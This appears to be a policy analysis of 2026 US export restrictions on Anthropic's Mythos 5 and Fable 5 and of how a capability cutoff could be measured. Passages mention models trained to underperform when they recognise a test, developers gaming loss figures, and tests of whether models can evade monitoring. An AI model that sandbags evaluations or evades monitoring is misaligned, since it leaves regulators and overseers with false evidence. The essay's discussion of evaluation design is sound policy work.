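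On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the order completely. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

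Lawyers questioned whether the department had the power to issue the order. The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, yet it covered every foreigner in the world. It also treated using a model as an export, although users never see the weights. Mayer Brown points out that this departs from BIS opinions on remote access going back to 2009. The government could reply that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules let companies in the United States give foreigners a compiled program even though an expert could laboriously work out its source code.

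Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee on 14 July. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler called the order a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing the most advanced models. Asked whether the administration would publish rules for the whole industry, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen." According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

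### Eighteen days without a cutoff

Much of the harm fell on foreign users. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. American users also lost access, although the order wasn't aimed at them.

Other developers could not look up which capability had triggered the order, or what level of it was too high. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the government. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) criticizes Anthropic and the department for negotiating out of public view for 18 days. Four House members from both parties had already asked for the technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress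 Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Without criteria, nobody could tell whether the department was holding Anthropic to a stricter standard than its competitors. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard evaluation process and proportionate remedies, which left officials with only blunt tools.

The lack of a cutoff also had advantages. Officials could act on a newly reported weakness in days and reverse themselves in less than three weeks, whereas the Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after BIS abandoned it. They could also restrict models that a compute cutoff might have exempted. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced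 the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were among those models, entry 4E091 would not have covered them even if BIS had enforced it.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary entry on the control list once it has identified the technical features that concern it. That would take longer than issuing a letter, but every developer could read the entry, and officials would have to decide what to measure.

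### Three candidate measures

Since nobody can calculate an AI model's abilities from its design, a capability cutoff has to be based on tests. The main candidates are tests of a particular dangerous skill, an index that combines many benchmarks, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

| | Dangerous-skill test | Composite index | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials measure it before export? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer kept the raw model |
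| Can a developer understate it? | Yes, unless evaluators control the test | Yes, unless evaluators control the test | Yes, very cheaply |
| Does it stay stable as tools and prompting improve? | No | No | Yes, but only because it ignores them |
| Does it track a named harm? | Yes | Loosely | Barely |

Developers can't measure any of these scores until they have done at least part of the training. That is a drawback for a rule meant to stop a dangerous model from being built, but not for an export rule.

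### Tests of dangerous skills

The UK's AI Security Institute has a test called The Last Ones, in which a model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps. The network has common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of its ten attempts.

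In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that on a 32-step network test that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the test once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. On a set of 41 recent flaws in browser software, the best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

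The two institutes published these results a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. So governments can test a model, at least for cyberattack capability, before its weights spread, though in this case they had no power to stop Moonshot from publishing them.

Ten attempts are too few to set a legal cutoff. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so a rule meant to cover any model able to finish the task would often miss it.

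Running more attempts makes the classification much more reliable. Suppose the rule puts a model in the stricter tier if it finishes at least three of 50 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% would have an 89% chance of being put in that tier, compared with 1.4% for a model with a true success rate of 1%. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate of about £65 for a full attempt at a similar simulated attack, so 50 attempts would cost about £3,250.

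The developer can understate the result by training the model to refuse or to do badly when it recognises a test. Less deliberately, it can give evaluators only the public version, whose safeguards may block the very behaviour they want to measure. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the evaluators ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards off. This follows the MTCR's principle of inherent capability, and a rule should specify the other test conditions as carefully as the MTCR Annex does for range:

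- the tools and prompts the evaluators use, which should be the best they know of
- the number of attempts and the inference compute allowed for each
- whether the evaluators may train the model further on the task

Testing without safeguards makes sense for weights but is less fair as a measure of a model that stays on its developer's computers. The relevant questions for that model are how hard it is for outsiders to get past the safeguards and how quickly the developer notices. Anthropic and the government were arguing about these questions in June, and a test without safeguards would not have settled them.

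A model's scores also rise after the test as users find better tools and prompts, and nobody can take back exported weights. The cutoff for weights therefore needs a wider margin, so that it covers models that can't quite complete the dangerous task yet.

Models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes the evaluation group METR as finding that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure. This is less of a problem for applying a cutoff than for ranking models. If a danger begins when models can handle 16-hour tasks, officials don't need to know whether a model can handle 20-hour or 200-hour ones. But they do need harder tests to detect new dangers that begin at higher capability levels.

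Skill tests are attractive mainly because they measure something close to the harm. Gupta and Reddie want export controls built on a definition of AI weaponisation that covers both deliberate misuse and "objective immediate capability". A system able to design new pathogens would count as weaponised whatever its developer intended. The capability part of the definition works much like the MTCR's capability test, and the misuse part like its rule about the buyer's intent. But a licensing official would need a much shorter list, because the definition also covers psychological harm and anything that gives one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, which could include a good translation program.

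Even a good test only approximates the real harm. The simulated networks are weakly defended, so a model that can break into them may not be able to break into a bank. Tests for biological weapons are even less realistic, because evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen and have to use written questions or harmless substitutes.

### Composite indices

A single benchmark is a poor long-term measure of capability. Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A cutoff of 85% would have picked out GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 the leading models all scored so close to the maximum that companies stopped reporting their results.

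An index avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The method of Ho and colleagues gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit better scores 73%. Researchers estimate all the values together from the scores of models tested on more than one benchmark. When an old benchmark becomes too easy, they can replace it with a harder one without changing the meaning of the scale. An index cutoff also doesn't become outdated when training gets more efficient, since it doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used.

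Researchers re-estimate the index's whole scale whenever they add scores, so an unchanged model just below the cutoff could move above it. A legal rule would have to specify a fixed version of the index and when officials may replace it.

A more serious problem is that the index averages across skills. Open-weight models take longer to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity than on general benchmarks, so two models with the same general score can differ considerably in their ability to attack computers. A model trained only to design biological viruses might score close to zero on an index of mathematics, coding and reading. An index suits a government that wants to protect a general lead, and it can help officials decide which models to test for specific skills.

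### Perplexity

To measure perplexity, evaluators take the raw model that comes out of pre-training, show it text it has never seen and record the probability p it gave to each fragment that came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments every time.

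In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed this score as a common yardstick for AI developers and reported OpenAI's own results. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross the first until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the two executives did not specify a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty. The proposal covers building models rather than exporting them, but an export rule could use the same score.

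OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, puts the next window of capability at 0.68 to 0.70 and thinks pre-training advances are conceivable as soon as 2027.

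One advantage of a loss cutoff over a compute cutoff is that it still catches a new model if the developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies use different test data and cut text into fragments of different lengths. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. If one cuts the passage into 250 fragments and the other into 200, their average losses per fragment are 0.80 and 1.00. Officials could make the results comparable by giving every company the same secret text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters. They would also need a copy of each model from before its later training, because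 that training changes how it predicts text.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but lists drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's own version of a composite index:

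| Model | Pre-training loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A cutoff at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's index is internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the exact scores, but the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to result from the choice of scale.

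Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would react. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his point that a developer could very easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, it might hold back some of the code in its training data until later in training. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

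The link between loss and any particular harm is the weakest. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say afterwards that models began solving open problems at a loss of 0.76, but that does not help determine the loss at which a model could guide someone through making a pathogen.

Instead of compute, Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. These measures fit Kaplan's concern about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, but an export official worried about cyberattacks would still need a test of a model's cyberattack capabilities.

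### Compute first, then a test

Testing every model would be pointless, since most are small or plainly harmless. A two-stage rule uses compute only to decide who must take the test, and the result then decides the tier. In its simplest form it would have three steps:

1. A developer that trains a model with more than a set number of operations submits it before exporting the weights or selling access abroad.
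2. Government evaluators run published tests for a few named dangers, under fixed conditions.
3. A model that passes the cutoff on any test goes into the stricter tier. One that comes close gets case-by-case review, and the rest need no licence.

Using a compute threshold to trigger a capability test keeps the advantage that developers know their compute in advance, and removes most of the harm from setting the threshold wrong. A harmless video model above the threshold would have to be tested, but would not face a presumption of denial. The testing threshold can therefore be much lower than an export cutoff could be.

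The compute trigger for testing has to be lower, given McCandlish's disclosure. A trigger at 10²⁶ operations would have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026, while one at 10²⁴ would probably have covered them. If an H100 averages 40% of its peak, as assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A developer with that budget can afford a few thousand pounds for tests, though a full biological evaluation would cost far more.

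Low loss is a good reason to test a model and could be a second trigger, but high loss is no reason to skip the test. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

The rule would also need a way to require tests of specialised models below the trigger, and it should allow retests when someone reports a new weakness. Under such a rule, the warning about Fable 5 would have led to a test with known conditions and cutoff. Officials might still have wanted to suspend access while they ran it, but the company would have known which result would end the suspension.

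### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in "Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance" (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025) that the law should target companies instead of models. It could cover companies whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a threshold. Much of the risk depends on what a company does as a whole, such as how well it guards its weights and how it uses unreleased models. Spending is also hard to hide from auditors, and a new training method doesn't take a large company below the threshold.

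California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Its heavier duties apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million.

A company-level trigger works well for duties such as secure storage, incident reports and access for evaluators. It can't be used to decide which exports to refuse, because one company may sell both a model that finds software flaws and a model that transcribes meetings. The June order was in practice aimed at Anthropic, but it still had to name two models and did not restrict the company's other products.

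A spending line can still determine which companies get tested. Any company above it could be required to submit every new model that improves on the company's own best results, however little compute the model used. That would close the gap McCandlish's disclosure revealed. Small companies would still need a trigger based on the model, since a laboratory with 20 employees and a good collection of viral sequences could build a dangerous model while spending far less than the line.

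Gupta and Reddie warn that when regulation depends on assets a few firms control, those firms gain influence over what evidence regulators see. This applies to any test that needs the developer's cooperation, and most strongly to a rule aimed only at the largest companies. Evaluators would depend less on developers if they wrote their own tests, ran them on government computers and could practise on open-weight models, which they can use without a developer's permission.
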